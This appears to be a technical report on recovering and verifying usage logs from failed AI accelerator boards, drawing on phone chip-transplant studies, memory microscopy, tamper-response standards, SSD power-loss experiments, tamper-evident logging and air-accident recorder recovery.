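A digital signature protects a log against changes. The chip uses a private key to compute a short code for each entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the entry. The entry itself stays in plain form, so it remains readable after the chip dies. An examiner can still check it as long as somebody kept the public key.

Some devices use a message authentication code, which takes less computation than a digital signature but needs the same secret key to create and to check. If the only copy of that key is lost with the chip, the log can still be read, but nobody can check whether it has been altered.

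Encryption prevents someone without the key from reading a log. Suppose an AI chip writes an entry to the board's flash every hour, encrypted under a 256-bit key that never leaves the chip. After a year, a voltage regulator shorts and burns out the AI chip but not the flash. The examiner reads every bit of the flash correctly in circuit, but the copy looks like random noise because the entries are still encrypted.

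Guessing the key is infeasible because there are about 10^77 possibilities. A billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 10^48 years to try them all. Knowing what a typical entry looks like doesn't help, because modern ciphers are designed to withstand attackers who know this. The record can't be read unless there is a flaw in the cipher or in how the chip uses it.

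The examiner might still learn how long the board ran without decrypting the record. Erased flash normally reads as all ones, so the boundary between encrypted entries and empty space is easy to see. If each entry has a fixed size and the chip writes one for every hour of operation, 8,760 entries mean a year of running time. This works only if the chip adds entries without overwriting old ones, and a designer could prevent it by filling the empty space with random data.

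Encrypted host drives are usually easier to read, because companies tend to keep recovery keys elsewhere so they can get their own data back when a server fails. An operator who blames a dead server for unreadable drives should be able to explain why no recovery key existed.

### Which chips had to move together in a Samsung phone

Examiners of damaged phones have faced this problem for years. Google has required phones to encrypt user data since Android 10, so examiners can't read that data from a copy of the flash alone. They usually transplant the flash and the chips needed for decryption to a donor board.

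*Forensic recovery via chip-transplantation in samsung smartphones* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) investigated which chips those are. In Samsung's premium phones, the memory (RAM) sits on top of the main processor. Models released since 2021 also have a secure element, a small security chip with six contacts that helps check the screen lock and manage keys. The researchers deliberately damaged six working phones, using three Galaxy Z Flip3s to study the secure element and three Galaxy S21 Ultras to study the processor.

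| Condition of the phone | Result |
|---|---|
| No secure element, pattern lock set | Started, but the correct pattern didn't unlock it |
| No secure element, no lock set | Stuck on a startup message; settings opened, but it couldn't save anything |
| Secure element from another phone of the same model, with the same pattern | The new chip communicated normally, but the pattern didn't unlock the phone |
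| Overheated processor, good RAM | Drew a steady current and didn't start |
| Good processor, overheated RAM | Same symptoms |
| Good processor, replacement RAM | Worked normally |

The swapped secure element is the most informative case. The two phones had the same model number and unlock pattern, so the swap must have failed because the replacement lacked something unique to the original chip. Song and colleagues conclude that the processor, secure element and flash must all be moved together, even if the owner never set a lock.

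The researchers also looked for ways to identify the damaged chip without removing it. A healthy board's current varied between 0.2 and 2.7 amperes as the phone started. With a damaged processor or damaged RAM, it settled at about 0.3 amperes. Thermal images couldn't distinguish the two faults, because the processor was the hottest spot in both. Removing the bad RAM distinguished them, because the current then dropped repeatedly below 0.25 amperes as the processor tried to start. The phone's diagnostic log was enough to identify a damaged secure element, because it filled with messages reporting a failure to communicate with the chip.

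Some of the repairs worked. Replacing the RAM revived the phone with damaged RAM, and running a wire around a broken contact restored a phone whose secure element had lost its connection. Replacing the RAM also worked on a Google Pixel 3 XL. The secure-element diagnosis didn't work on a Pixel 3, because the phone never started with simulated damage to its security chip.

The study gives no overall success rate, and six phones would be too few for a useful one. None of the six tests was a transplant of all three chips to a donor board, so they show which parts are necessary but not how often the whole operation succeeds. Song and colleagues cite a 2018 study that moved intact memory, processor and encryption chips to donor boards. They also left out the handling of the flash, which earlier studies had covered. They did not recover data in any test after destroying the processor or the secure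 element.

### The same operation on an accelerator

The flash chip is the easy part of an accelerator to move, but if the key is in the AI chip, the examiner has to move that as well. An H100's main piece of silicon covers about 814 square millimeters and shares a package with its memory stacks. The package has thousands of contacts, compared with a secure element's six, and uneven heating can warp it.

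Technicians can move large GPUs, though. O'Gara and colleagues mention 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers, which included moving the GPUs to new circuit boards. An H100's package is more complicated, but the reports suggest that size alone doesn't rule out a transplant. Replacing only the memory, Samsung-style, would be much harder, because the memory stacks and the AI chip share a base inside the package.

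A transplant helps if the board is dead but the AI chip still works. If the AI chip is dead, a donor board with its own AI chip has the wrong key, just like the secure element from the second phone. A blow to a phone might crack the processor and miss the secure element, but on an accelerator board the key would be in the chip that uses nearly all of the power and that a shorted regulator is most likely to destroy.

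Many broken AI chips still partly work. One with faulty arithmetic units or a bad memory link might still run the small internal controller that handles keys. But the chip can't use a key unless it gets far enough through startup. Song and colleagues' processor was undamaged but couldn't start without its RAM. A manufacturer could add a recovery mode that starts only the key controller, which would probably recover more records than any laboratory technique. No accelerator maker appears to have published such a mode.

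A fleet of 10,000 boards would lose about 36 encrypted records a year if its boards failed to boot and needed replacing at the same rate as Delta's A100s, and if a dead AI chip caused every failure. This estimate is very rough because the rate is based on only four boards.

### What a microscope can read in a dead chip

Researchers have found many ways to extract secrets from security chips, including exploiting software flaws, briefly disturbing the supply voltage and measuring radio emissions. Most of these methods require a working chip. Microscopy can work on a dead one because some types of memory leave a physical trace of the data they held.

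The physical trace a stored key leaves depends on the type of memory. In some fuse memory, a microscope may show which links a current has altered. Many newer chips use antifuses, in which a voltage pulse punches a conducting path through a thin insulating layer. In flash and EEPROM, the trapped charge can make a cell look brighter or darker in an electron microscope.

Most published results on flash come from old manufacturing generations, which engineers name by a nominal feature size. In 2016, a peer-reviewed paper by Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods described reading stored bits from flash in 350-nanometer microcontrollers and a 210-nanometer smart card chip. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) applied electron microscopy to the flash in a 250-nanometer chip, with help from an industrial partner to improve the images. It also explains that competing methods, which scan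 the cells with a fine probe, require expensive equipment, and that with one of them it is extremely difficult to prepare an entire memory array from a single sample.

*World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) reports using an electron microscope to recover crash data from a severely damaged airbag module. This is the closest case to reading a dead accelerator's flash, because the data was a log and the device was badly damaged.

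Memory cells are smaller in newer chips, but not by as much as the generation's name suggests. *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) examined a programmable chip of about the 55-nanometer generation, whose flash cells measured 280 by 660 nanometers, large enough to see with an ordinary optical microscope. The images show the cells' locations but not their contents. The 2024 work by Zeng and colleagues addresses retrieving the data itself, from 40-nanometer flash.

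The best-known result for fuse memory also comes from a 40-nanometer chip. Raspberry Pi had offered a prize for extracting a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller, and in January 2025 it announced that the security company IOActive had read antifuse bits in the chip. As first reported, the method showed neighboring cells only in pairs, so distinguishing the two cells in each pair would take more work.

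TSMC makes the H100 on a process from its 5-nanometer generation, several generations beyond any of these chips. Processes that advanced generally don't offer built-in flash, so a permanent key in the AI chip would probably be in fuse memory, and the flash results would be relevant only to other chips on the board. The RP2350 result is relevant to the AI chip, but nobody seems to have published a similar reading of a current AI chip. An examiner would have to find the fuses in a huge chip with denser wiring and an unpublished layout, and a short circuit might already have melted that area.

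The fuses may not contain the usable key. A designer can scramble the stored bits with a second secret built into the chip's circuits. Or the chip can derive its key from tiny manufacturing variations each time it starts, using a physical unclonable function (PUF), so that the key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off. *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018) describes a variant that permanently damages the insulating layer in some cells, and argues that mild damage is much harder to see under a microscope than the full breakdown in an ordinary antifuse.

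If the fuses do hold the key, the main difficulty is reaching and reading them at all, because an examiner could correct a few misread bits by trial and error. Suppose the examiner misreads 1% of the bits in a 256-bit key. The chance of getting the whole key right is only 0.99^256, or about 8%, but a typical attempt would have just two or three wrong bits. There are about 9 billion ways to flip up to five bits, and an ordinary computer could test them all against one log entry in minutes.

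O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion-beam tools are getting cheaper, while shrinking features and extra wiring layers make chips harder to attack. Manufacturers also have good reason to block these methods, because anyone who could read a key from a dead chip could probably read one from a working chip too and use it to forge records. Recovering a log shouldn't depend on microscopy, because microscopy couldn't read the key from a secure enough chip.

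### How an accident can erase a key

A key can also be lost without the chip failing. Tamper response automatically erases keys or data when a device detects interference or abnormal conditions. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adapting it to AI hardware, perhaps with security standards similar to the top two levels of FIPS 140.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3, is the current US government standard for hardware and software that protects keys. Intruders sometimes overheat a chip or change its supply voltage to make it leak secrets, so the upper levels of the standard's four cover both. According to atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020), a Level 3 device needs either environmental failure protection (circuits that detect abnormal temperature or voltage and respond) or environmental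 failure testing (a laboratory exposes the device to such conditions and checks that it fails safely). A Level 4 device must have the protection.

The device doesn't have to erase anything in response. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) Security Policy Requirements* (Hawes, Calis and Crombie, 2023) requires manufacturers to state whether the device shuts down or erases its unprotected secrets, and to give the temperature range. If an accelerator had this certification, an inspector could look up the answer before an accident. NIST is still adding to the rules, most recently with guidance on environmental testing in November 2026 (*FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*).

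The IBM 4769 is a security card that plugs into a server, and NIST's *Certificate #4079* lists it at Level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard. In the card's installation manual, IBM (2021) warns that if "tampering or accident" triggers any sensor, the card erases its protected memory, including the key it needs to operate. The card is then dead, and "there is no recovery". Removing the batteries without following the replacement procedure has the same effect. IBM tells owners to store the card between 1 and 60 °C, but doesn't give the temperature at which the sensors trigger.

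Thales' *Tamper Events* describes a more forgiving design. If the temperature or voltage goes too far out of range, the security module halts, but it decommissions itself only if its owner has enabled a policy to do so. In milder cases it only logs a warning, which clears once conditions return to normal.

An accelerator using IBM's approach could lose its record even if nobody tampered with it. If a coolant pump failed and the board overheated, a sensor could trip and cause the security circuit to erase the log's key. Even if the GPU shut down in time to work again later and the flash was undamaged, nobody could ever read the log's old entries. A power fault could also erase the key by tripping the voltage sensor.

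The examiner's own work could also trigger erasure. An early FIPS 140-3 draft from NIST (2009), since superseded, would have required Level 3 devices to erase their secrets as soon as anyone opened a cover. An examiner could not remove a chip at over 200 °C without risking erasure if the key's temperature sensor still had power. Before touching a protected board, an examiner should find out what triggers erasure and whether a battery has to stay connected.

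Wider limits make accidental erasure less likely but let intruders do more without triggering it. Narrow limits are especially prone to false alarms next to a GPU, because the GPU runs hot and its power draw changes abruptly. If one board in a thousand had a false alarm each year, an operator with 10,000 boards would lose ten records a year. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about false alarms interrupting training runs, and note that existing protections have had little testing on high-performance AI chips.

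They also list harsher responses, such as blowing fuses, releasing acid onto the silicon or igniting a thin reactive layer on the chip. These would rule out microscopy, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive GPU. Another option is an enclosure whose manufacturing variations supply the key. It protects the data without a battery while the power is off, but if an accident cracked the enclosure, the key could not be rebuilt.

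Erasing the key suits a bank, which would rather lose a key than have it stolen and can keep a backup. With a usage log, the board's owner is the one being inspected and may want the record destroyed. An owner could overheat a board on purpose and claim that the pump failed. The better design is to have the tamper response erase the signing key, so that nobody can forge new entries, and to keep the old entries readable without any key that the board can erase.

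### Designs that keep the record readable

The board can encrypt its records to an auditor's public key. It makes a random key for each entry, encrypts the entry with it, and then locks that key with the auditor's public key. Only the auditor's private key, which is never on the board, can unlock it. The AI chip then discards the random key. If the chip dies, an examiner copies the flash and the auditor decrypts the copy.

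The encrypted entries take up little storage. A 32-byte entry might need another 48 bytes for the encryption, so hourly entries would take up about 700 kilobytes a year, and 16 megabytes of flash memory would last more than 20 years. The chip should also sign each entry, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a false one.

The operator has to trust the auditor with everything in the log. Anyone who stole the auditor's private key could read the logs of every board that used it, though giving each operator a different auditor key would limit the damage. Somebody could also copy the flash now and decrypt it years later if the public-key method turned out to be weak. The operator can't read the log to check what it reveals unless the board also encrypts a copy to the operator's own key.

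**Escrowing or splitting the key.** In escrow, a third party keeps a copy of each board's decryption key. This works even for a log encrypted under a single key in the AI chip, if someone copied the key before the chip died. The escrow holder can read any log it obtains, and a break-in at its offices could expose every board's key.

Splitting the key reduces that risk. Suppose the key is the number 7. The manufacturer draws the line y = 7 + 5x and gives three parties one point each, at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 12, 17 and 22. Any two parties can draw the line through their points and recover the key, which is the value of y at x = 0. One party can't do this alone, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so a single point reveals nothing about the key.

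If the manufacturer, the auditor and the operator each held one share, the auditor and the manufacturer could recover a log without the operator, who would have to trust them not to do so without good reason. Key escrow has a poor political record. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to let agencies with legal authority listen to encrypted calls. Two agencies were each to hold half of every key. Objections over privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept the chip from wide adoption.

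A separate security chip with its own power supply could keep the key after the AI chip dies. Some A100 boards already carry a security chip, though NVIDIA doesn't describe it as storing log keys. An examiner could wire it up in place or move it to a donor board, much as with Samsung's secure element. This approach gives up the least confidentiality, since the chip can require authorization before it decrypts anything.

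The record is now lost if the security chip dies, but that should happen less often than the AI chip dying, because the security chip uses little power and stays fairly cool. A worse problem would be a security chip that works only with its original AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues recommend this pairing to stop people from reassembling boards out of mixed parts. It would also stop an examiner from using a donor board, unless the manufacturer let authorized examiners override it.

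**Leaving a signed log unencrypted** is the simplest and most durable design, because anybody who can read the flash can read the log. That includes repair shops, buyers of used boards and thieves. One board's total running hours reveal little, but hourly figures for arithmetic and network traffic across a whole cluster could show when a company trained a model and roughly how large it was. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even the fear of such leaks could push AI developers to race harder.

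| Design | If the AI chip dies | Other ways to lose access | Who could read the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key only in the AI chip | Unreadable | Tamper response | Nobody without the working chip |
| Auditor's public key | Readable by the auditor | Loss of the auditor's private key | The auditor, or anyone who steals that key |
| Escrowed key | Readable with the escrowed copy | Loss of the copy | The escrow holder, or anyone who breaks in |
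| Key split three ways | Readable with two shares | Loss of two shares | Any two holders who cooperate |
| Separate security chip | Readable if the chip works without its original AI chip | Death of the security chip, or tamper response | Whoever the chip's rules authorize |
| Signed, unencrypted log | Readable by anyone | None, if the flash survives | Anyone with access to the board |

A board could keep the running total signed but unencrypted, and encrypt the hourly details to an auditor's key. Anyone, including the operator, could then read the total after any failure that left the flash intact. The operator might need it to support an honest declaration.

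## Does a surviving record cover the last minutes, and can it be trusted?

Even a complete copy of a dead board's flash may hold a usage record that ends before the board failed. Accelerators and servers collect usage data in volatile memory and write it to flash or a drive only occasionally, so a sudden failure destroys any data not yet written.

A complete record can also be false. The operator usually controls the server, its software and the board, and may have had months to edit a log or swap a chip before anyone asked to see them.

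### How much a sudden failure can erase

NVIDIA's running-time counter is part of the black-box object, which the driver periodically writes ("flushes") to the InfoROM. NVIDIA's command-line tool reports when the latest flush began and how long it took, but only for flushes "during the current run". The function *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_last_bbx_flush_time* gives the duration in microseconds. According to a comment in NVIDIA's driver code, the query returns a "not ready" status if no flush has happened yet.

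These documents don't give the interval between flushes or specify whether an ordinary shutdown triggers one. The "not ready" status suggests that the driver doesn't flush as soon as it loads, so a board that fails shortly after starting may add nothing to its record. The query covers only the current run, so after a repair and restart it can't show when the last flush before the failure took place.

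The interval should be easy to measure on a working board with a script that queries the timestamp every second for a day and records each change. The result would apply best to a failed board with the same model and driver version.

If the driver writes to the record every T minutes and the board fails without warning at a random moment, the record loses between 0 and T minutes, or T/2 on average. The table shows this loss for several intervals. The first three are the ones Dell suggests for logging GPU readings on the host, and the daily interval is a pessimistic guess for comparison.

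| Time between writes | Average loss | Largest loss | Writes that must fail in a row to leave a 30-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 518,400 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 43,200 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 720 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 30 |

The counter loses the time since its last write at every sudden failure, and these losses add up in a running total. With hourly writes, 100 sudden failures would remove about 50 hours from the total, usually between 44 and 56. Losing 30 days this way would take about 1,440 failures.

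If months are missing, there must be another cause. The failure may have damaged old data, the driver may have stopped writing long before, or somebody may have erased the record. The position of the gap is a clue, because a sudden failure removes the newest entries, while a full log that overwrites itself loses the oldest. NVIDIA's per-process accounting data is kept in a fixed-size buffer, where entries for new programs replace the oldest ones.

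A gap in the middle of the record fits neither pattern, but an overloaded logger can cause one. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested several logging systems under heavy load and found that the existing ones dropped 31% to 98% of their entries. Those systems record a program's requests to the operating system, which can arrive in enormous numbers, so the same kind of overload would not explain a gap on a board that writes one entry an hour.

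The host's log should have a smaller gap than the board's, or none. When only the accelerator fails, the host keeps running and saving its log, including the error that marks the failure. The host loses its last entries only if the whole server crashes or loses power.

### Interrupted writes

A power failure in the middle of a write can damage earlier entries as well as the new one. *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault* (Zheng, Tucek and colleagues, 2016) explains that a NAND chip writes a page in several rounds, adding charge and checking the result until the cells reach the right level. If the power fails between rounds, the page can have more errors than the error-correcting code can repair. Flash that stores two bits per cell usually assigns them to different pages, so an interrupted write can also corrupt a page that was finished earlier.

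The drive's address map is another weak point. SSDs keep recent changes to the map in volatile memory, and high-quality drives have a capacitor with enough energy to save them when the power fails. If those changes are lost, the drive may return an old version of a file even though the new version is already in the flash. It may also find two versions that both look current and pick the wrong one. In either case, an examiner who reads the flash chips directly might find log entries that the drive no longer returns.

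On small flash chips, software has to erase a block before reusing it. If the block contains the only copy of a counter, a power failure between the erase and the rewrite destroys the whole total. A safer design writes the new value to a second location, checks it, and only then erases the old one. *On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (2025) also warns against updating a sole copy in place.

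NVIDIA hasn't published which design the InfoROM uses. Even with the risky design, a failure would rarely interrupt a write. If the driver wrote once an hour and each write took a twentieth of a second, about one in 72,000 randomly timed failures would do so. An interruption is more likely when the fault itself prompts a write, as a memory error does.

### Power-cut experiments on drives

Nobody seems to have published a power-cut test of an accelerator's InfoROM. The available experiments tested SSDs, so they apply to the host's drives.

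The largest study of how SSDs handle sudden power loss is dated, since its drives are from 2009 to 2012. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 SSDs from six manufacturers. They filled each drive with records that contained a checksum, a time and an intended location. While several programs overwrote records at random, a separate circuit cut the drive's power without warning. The researchers then restarted the drive and checked every record. They repeated this process for a total of more than 3,000 power cuts.

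Fourteen of the 17 drives lost or damaged data that should have survived, mostly recent writes. Nine drives dropped some writes or applied them in the wrong order, though a bug in the Linux version caused many of these errors. One drive had such errors after every power cut with the old Linux version and after 4% of cuts with a corrected one. Three drives left records that were part new and part old. In some of these, the first 3,584 bytes of a 4,096-byte record were new and the last 512 were old. The researchers found 72 records with this pattern, each the last one the drive had saved before the cut.

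Two drives did much worse. One lost access to 30.5% of its records after eight power cuts, probably because its internal map was damaged. Another stopped responding after 136. These two failures occurred in about 3,500 cuts, under a workload designed to be stressful. A power cut can therefore make months of host logs inaccessible, but the logs may still be on the flash. The drive that stopped responding still drew a normal amount of power, and a recovery company can sometimes rebuild a damaged map.

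Five of the drives had a capacitor or similar protection against power loss. Three of those five were the only SSDs in the study with no failures. The fourth still dropped writes, and the fifth had corrupted bits and half-written records. Drives made for servers usually have this protection, so an accelerator server's drives should do better than the sample as a whole.

Ahmadian, Taheri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives*, let the voltage fall gradually, as it does when a real power supply drains. They tested six SSDs of three models and found that a power cut could destroy data up to about 700 milliseconds after the drive had confirmed saving it. Turning off the drive's cache didn't prevent this. When the drives were only reading, the power cuts damaged no data, so logs that nobody is updating should be fairly safe.

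Newer evidence is more limited. Neowin's *Your SSD can lose data on power outage even after proper flushing* (2022) describes an informal test of eight consumer drives that used NVMe, the usual connection for current SSDs. Russ Bishop, a programmer at Apple, pulled the cable on each drive, and two lost data that they had already confirmed as saved. *On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* reports that researchers have used Zheng and colleagues' method on dozens of SSDs and seen the same kinds of failure, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

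Software can't always determine whether a write is safe. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) points out that NVMe's command for emptying the cache reports success even when the drive has no active cache and the command does nothing. A success message therefore doesn't prove that the command moved any data to flash.

### What integrity checks can show

A checksum is the weakest check because calculating one requires no secret key. If the InfoROM's checksum is valid, its data is unlikely to have been damaged by accident, but a person who knows the method can change the running-time counter and calculate a matching checksum.

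A digital signature is much harder to forge, but it doesn't show that the log is complete. If someone deletes a month of individually signed entries, the remaining signatures are still valid.

A hash chain links the entries. A hash function reduces any data to a short value, and finding different data with the same value is infeasible. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes its hash and every later one.

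A toy version starts at zero and, for each day, multiplies the previous value by 3, adds the hours the board ran, and keeps the last two digits. Three days of 24 hours give 24, 96 and 12. If somebody changes the second day to zero hours, the values become 24, 72 and 40. An auditor who had noted the original final value of 12 would see that the log had changed.

Without that note, the auditor would see nothing wrong, because anyone can recalculate the chain. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, makes the same point about its own design. Detecting a complete replacement takes a signature, a remote timestamp, or a checkpoint kept by someone else.

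Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, add a secret key that changes after every entry. Leaving out their encryption and access controls, the method is:

Y_j = H(Y_{j−1}, D_j)

Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)

A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

D_j is entry number j, H is the hash function and Y_j is the chain value. Z_j is a message authentication code calculated with the key A_j. After each entry, the machine replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds A_501 but can't work backward to A_500, so they can't forge any of the first 500 entries. An auditor who kept the first key can recalculate every later key and check the whole log.

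Schneier and Kelsey state that an intruder controls everything the machine writes after the takeover, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it. Their method also assumes that the machine starts out uncompromised. An accelerator's owner has the board from the first day, so the method would help only if the key were inside a chip that the owner couldn't read or control.

Cutting entries off the end is a particular problem because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Zhao and colleagues describe how an attacker can do this when a system stores old authentication codes unencrypted. The attacker deletes the newest entries and restores the code that was current before they were written.

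An attacker who shortens a log can then crash the machine to make the missing entries look like the result of an ordinary crash. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) studies this attack. Its defense uses two keys, one that changes with every entry and one that changes at random intervals, which makes it harder to return the log to an earlier state unnoticed. *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) proposes another design that protects old entries and can also recover from a crash.

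Avizheh and colleagues also give a limit on how much log damage a crash can explain. If the machine's temporary memory holds at most ten entries, an ordinary crash can lose ten new entries and leave up to ten stored ones unreliable. If entries are hourly, that would explain a gap of less than a day, but not a log that ends 30 days before the board failed. The examiner needs independent evidence of when the failure happened, such as the host's log or errors from neighboring GPUs.

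Regular checkpoints would settle many of these cases. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) recommends recording a hash of the whole log together with the number of entries. Suppose a board sent such a checkpoint to an auditor on June 1, when its log had 8,000 entries. If an examiner later recovers only 7,280, at least 720 are missing. The checkpoint is under 100 bytes and reveals almost nothing about the work.

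### Counters that only rise

An owner could defeat even a signed and chained log by copying the flash in January, running the board for a month, and then restoring the January copy. Every entry in the restored log would be genuine. A counter that can't go down would expose this if it was stored outside the flash.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a counter for security blocks inside an AI chip. Each block would record in permanent memory, such as antifuses, how many licenses it had used. If the counter showed 52 licenses and the recovered log only 48, the log would be incomplete or out of date. But a counter inside a dead AI chip is very hard to read, so this check would work after a failure only if the chip had sent signed copies of the count somewhere else before it failed.

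Existing boards offer a limited check on whether a record has been altered. NVIDIA's tool can't clear the aggregate ECC error counts on the A100 generation or later. If the count on such a board is lower than in an earlier reading, somebody may have rewritten the InfoROM or swapped the board. A software bug may also have produced a wrong reading, as on the H100 servers that displayed an impossible error count.

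### Traces of erasure or substitution

**Old copies in flash.** NAND controllers don't erase old versions of data right away, so copies of a deleted log can survive. *Chip-Off Digital Forensics*, by Sheremetov of the recovery company Rusolut, describes a former employee accused of stealing a client database. An ordinary examination of the employee's USB drive found no trace of the database. When examiners read the memory chip directly, they found several old versions of a folder listing, which showed the database files appearing, their timestamps changing, and the files being deleted. The files couldn't be recovered, but the listings were evidence that they had been on the drive.

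Similar traces could survive on a host's SSD or in a management controller's NAND flash. They disappear when the flash controller erases the old blocks, which it can do on its own whenever the drive has power. Many operating systems also signal to an SSD which space deleted files occupied, so that it can clear that space sooner. Finding no old copies therefore proves little. Servers also routinely delete old logs to free up space, so a surviving copy of a deleted log doesn't prove concealment.

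SSDs keep wear counts, which record how much data they have written and how often they have erased their flash. If monitoring software wrote 10 gigabytes a day for three years, the drive should have recorded at least 11 terabytes of writes. A total of 200 gigabytes would mean that the drive was much newer than the logs it was supposed to contain. Someone may have innocently replaced a failed drive, but that should have left a repair ticket or an invoice. Small flash chips generally have no such counter, so this check is unlikely to work on the InfoROM.

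The serial number that NVIDIA's software reports should match the one printed on the board. If it doesn't, someone may have replaced the flash chip or copied another board's contents onto it. A repair shop might do either for good reasons. A match is weak evidence of authenticity, since a careful forger would make the numbers match.

An examiner can also compare the GPU's unique identifier, which isn't printed on the board, with those in old host logs to see whether the same GPU was in the server all along. Logs that identify a GPU only by number, such as "GPU 3", are less useful because the numbering can change when a server restarts, as NVIDIA warns. GPUs on the same board may also share a board serial number.

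Suppose the host's logs show the driver loaded for 24,000 hours, but the board's running-time counter reads 20,000. If the board saves the counter every hour, a sudden failure loses half an hour on average, so it would take about 8,000 failures to lose 4,000 hours. It is far more likely that the board was replaced or the counter was rewritten.

A counter that runs only while the driver is loaded may be correct even if it is well below the server's total running time. On Linux, the driver unloads between jobs unless persistence mode is on, so a server can be on for months with the driver loaded for only part of that time.

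A counter may also be higher than the host's logs can explain because the logs are incomplete, or because the board spent time in another server or with a previous owner. Purchase and transfer records could help distinguish these causes.

The management controller's log provides another comparison, because it can record a server's power and temperature even when no driver is loaded. But the controller has its own clock, which may drift, use a different time zone or reset to a default date after losing power. Before treating a mismatch in dates as suspicious, an examiner should use an event that both logs recorded, such as a restart, to line up the two clocks.

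## What have investigators recovered from wrecked or disputed devices?

Air accident investigators regularly have to read memory from electronics that have burned, sunk or hit the ground at high speed. Their cases are a useful check on the laboratory trials, in which researchers usually chose the damage and knew what the memory contained. None of the cases involves an AI accelerator board, but several involve ordinary circuit boards with small memory chips, which are fairly similar.

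### Protected recorders and ordinary electronics

An airliner's two "black boxes" are the flight data recorder, which stores figures such as speed and altitude, and the cockpit voice recorder. Each keeps its memory in a strong, insulated module. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigators recover black boxes from UPS plane crash, detail data recovery process*, these recorders can withstand an impact of 3,400 g lasting 6.5 milliseconds, half an hour at 1,100 °C, and the water pressure at 20,000 feet. An accelerator board has no such protection, so a recorder that survives a fire is poor evidence that a board would. The recorder cases are more useful for learning what examiners can do with a damaged memory board once they have opened the module.

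The aircraft's other computers are a closer match to accelerator boards. Engine controllers, brake controllers and navigation computers keep fault histories in nonvolatile memory to help mechanics, much as NVIDIA's InfoROM keeps error counts for people who maintain servers. *Non Volatile Memory*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, explains that US and European rules require crash protection only for the two recorders. Memory in other equipment is particularly vulnerable to heat, and finding the right units in wreckage can take a long time. Like NVIDIA's running-time counter, these records can also lack dates. Terrain warning systems, for example, often store up to 200 alerts in order but without times.

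Memory can stay intact when the machine around it no longer works. In 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart in flight and pieces of it went through the left wing, but the crew landed safely in Singapore. Urdiroz (2012), in *Manufacturer’s perspective*, explains how Airbus helped investigators get the maintenance data, which they needed because the flight data recorder hadn't captured every failure. The data was on a pair of server units that each stored about 10 gigabytes. The aircraft had no electrical power, so the investigators had the supplier's workshop in Singapore copy the disk.

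To preserve the evidence, Airbus tells investigators never to read such a unit by installing it in another aircraft. The same caution applies to moving an accelerator's original flash chip to a donor board. The A380's data showed when each cockpit alert started, but not how long it stayed on the screen.

### How BEA reads a damaged memory

BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reads both kinds of memory. Delbarre's *Collecte, préservation et exploitation des systèmes avioniques et équipements bord* sets out its rules for unprotected equipment. Investigators at the scene must never switch a device back on, and should turn it off if it is running. If it has been underwater, they rinse it with plenty of fresh water and transport it in a container filled with the same. They leave drying to the laboratory, presumably because salt corrodes metal faster once air reaches it.

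If the device is in fairly good shape, BEA inspects it, X-rays it, repairs it if necessary, and switches it on in the laboratory or on a test bench. If it is in bad shape, the staff dry the boards in an oven, remove the memory chips, clean and test them, and read the raw data.

BEA's *Extraction* describes how staff remove a chip, controlling its temperature throughout to limit the risk of losing data, and then read it with equipment built for investigations. If the package is broken, they work directly on the silicon, using a probe station to recreate the damaged connections. They prefer to leave volatile memory chips in place, but that wouldn't help with an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory once the power was off.

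BEA's procedure resembles the sequence of methods phone examiners use, which suggests the methods aren't specific to one kind of device. BEA doesn't give a success rate for any step.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams found the wreckage in April 2011. The recorders had spent 23 months under 3,900 meters of water by the time the teams raised them.

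Rosenkrans reports in *Time to Reflect* (2012) that BEA investigators were ready to cut open memory chips and read them bit by bit under a microscope, but didn't need to. Although only the flight data recorder's protected module remained, the memory board inside had no visible damage. The staff cleaned the board, dried it in an oven for 36 hours, and checked that its electrical impedance matched that of undamaged boards. They then read each memory chip in full before using the manufacturer's equipment to extract the flight data.

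One of the voice recorder's two memory boards had a cracked capacitor and a cracked resistor, and the other had breaks in two of the parts that select memory addresses. BEA dried the boards for 42 hours, replaced the broken parts, and downloaded the audio with the manufacturer's equipment.

The download looked successful, but the tracks were a few dozen seconds too short and the crash wasn't at the end of them. The recorder stored pointers marking where a reader should start and stop, and these were inconsistent. BEA used the raw contents of every memory chip to work out the correct pointers, then put the data in order with its own software. This produced recordings of the expected length, more than two hours on the longest tracks.

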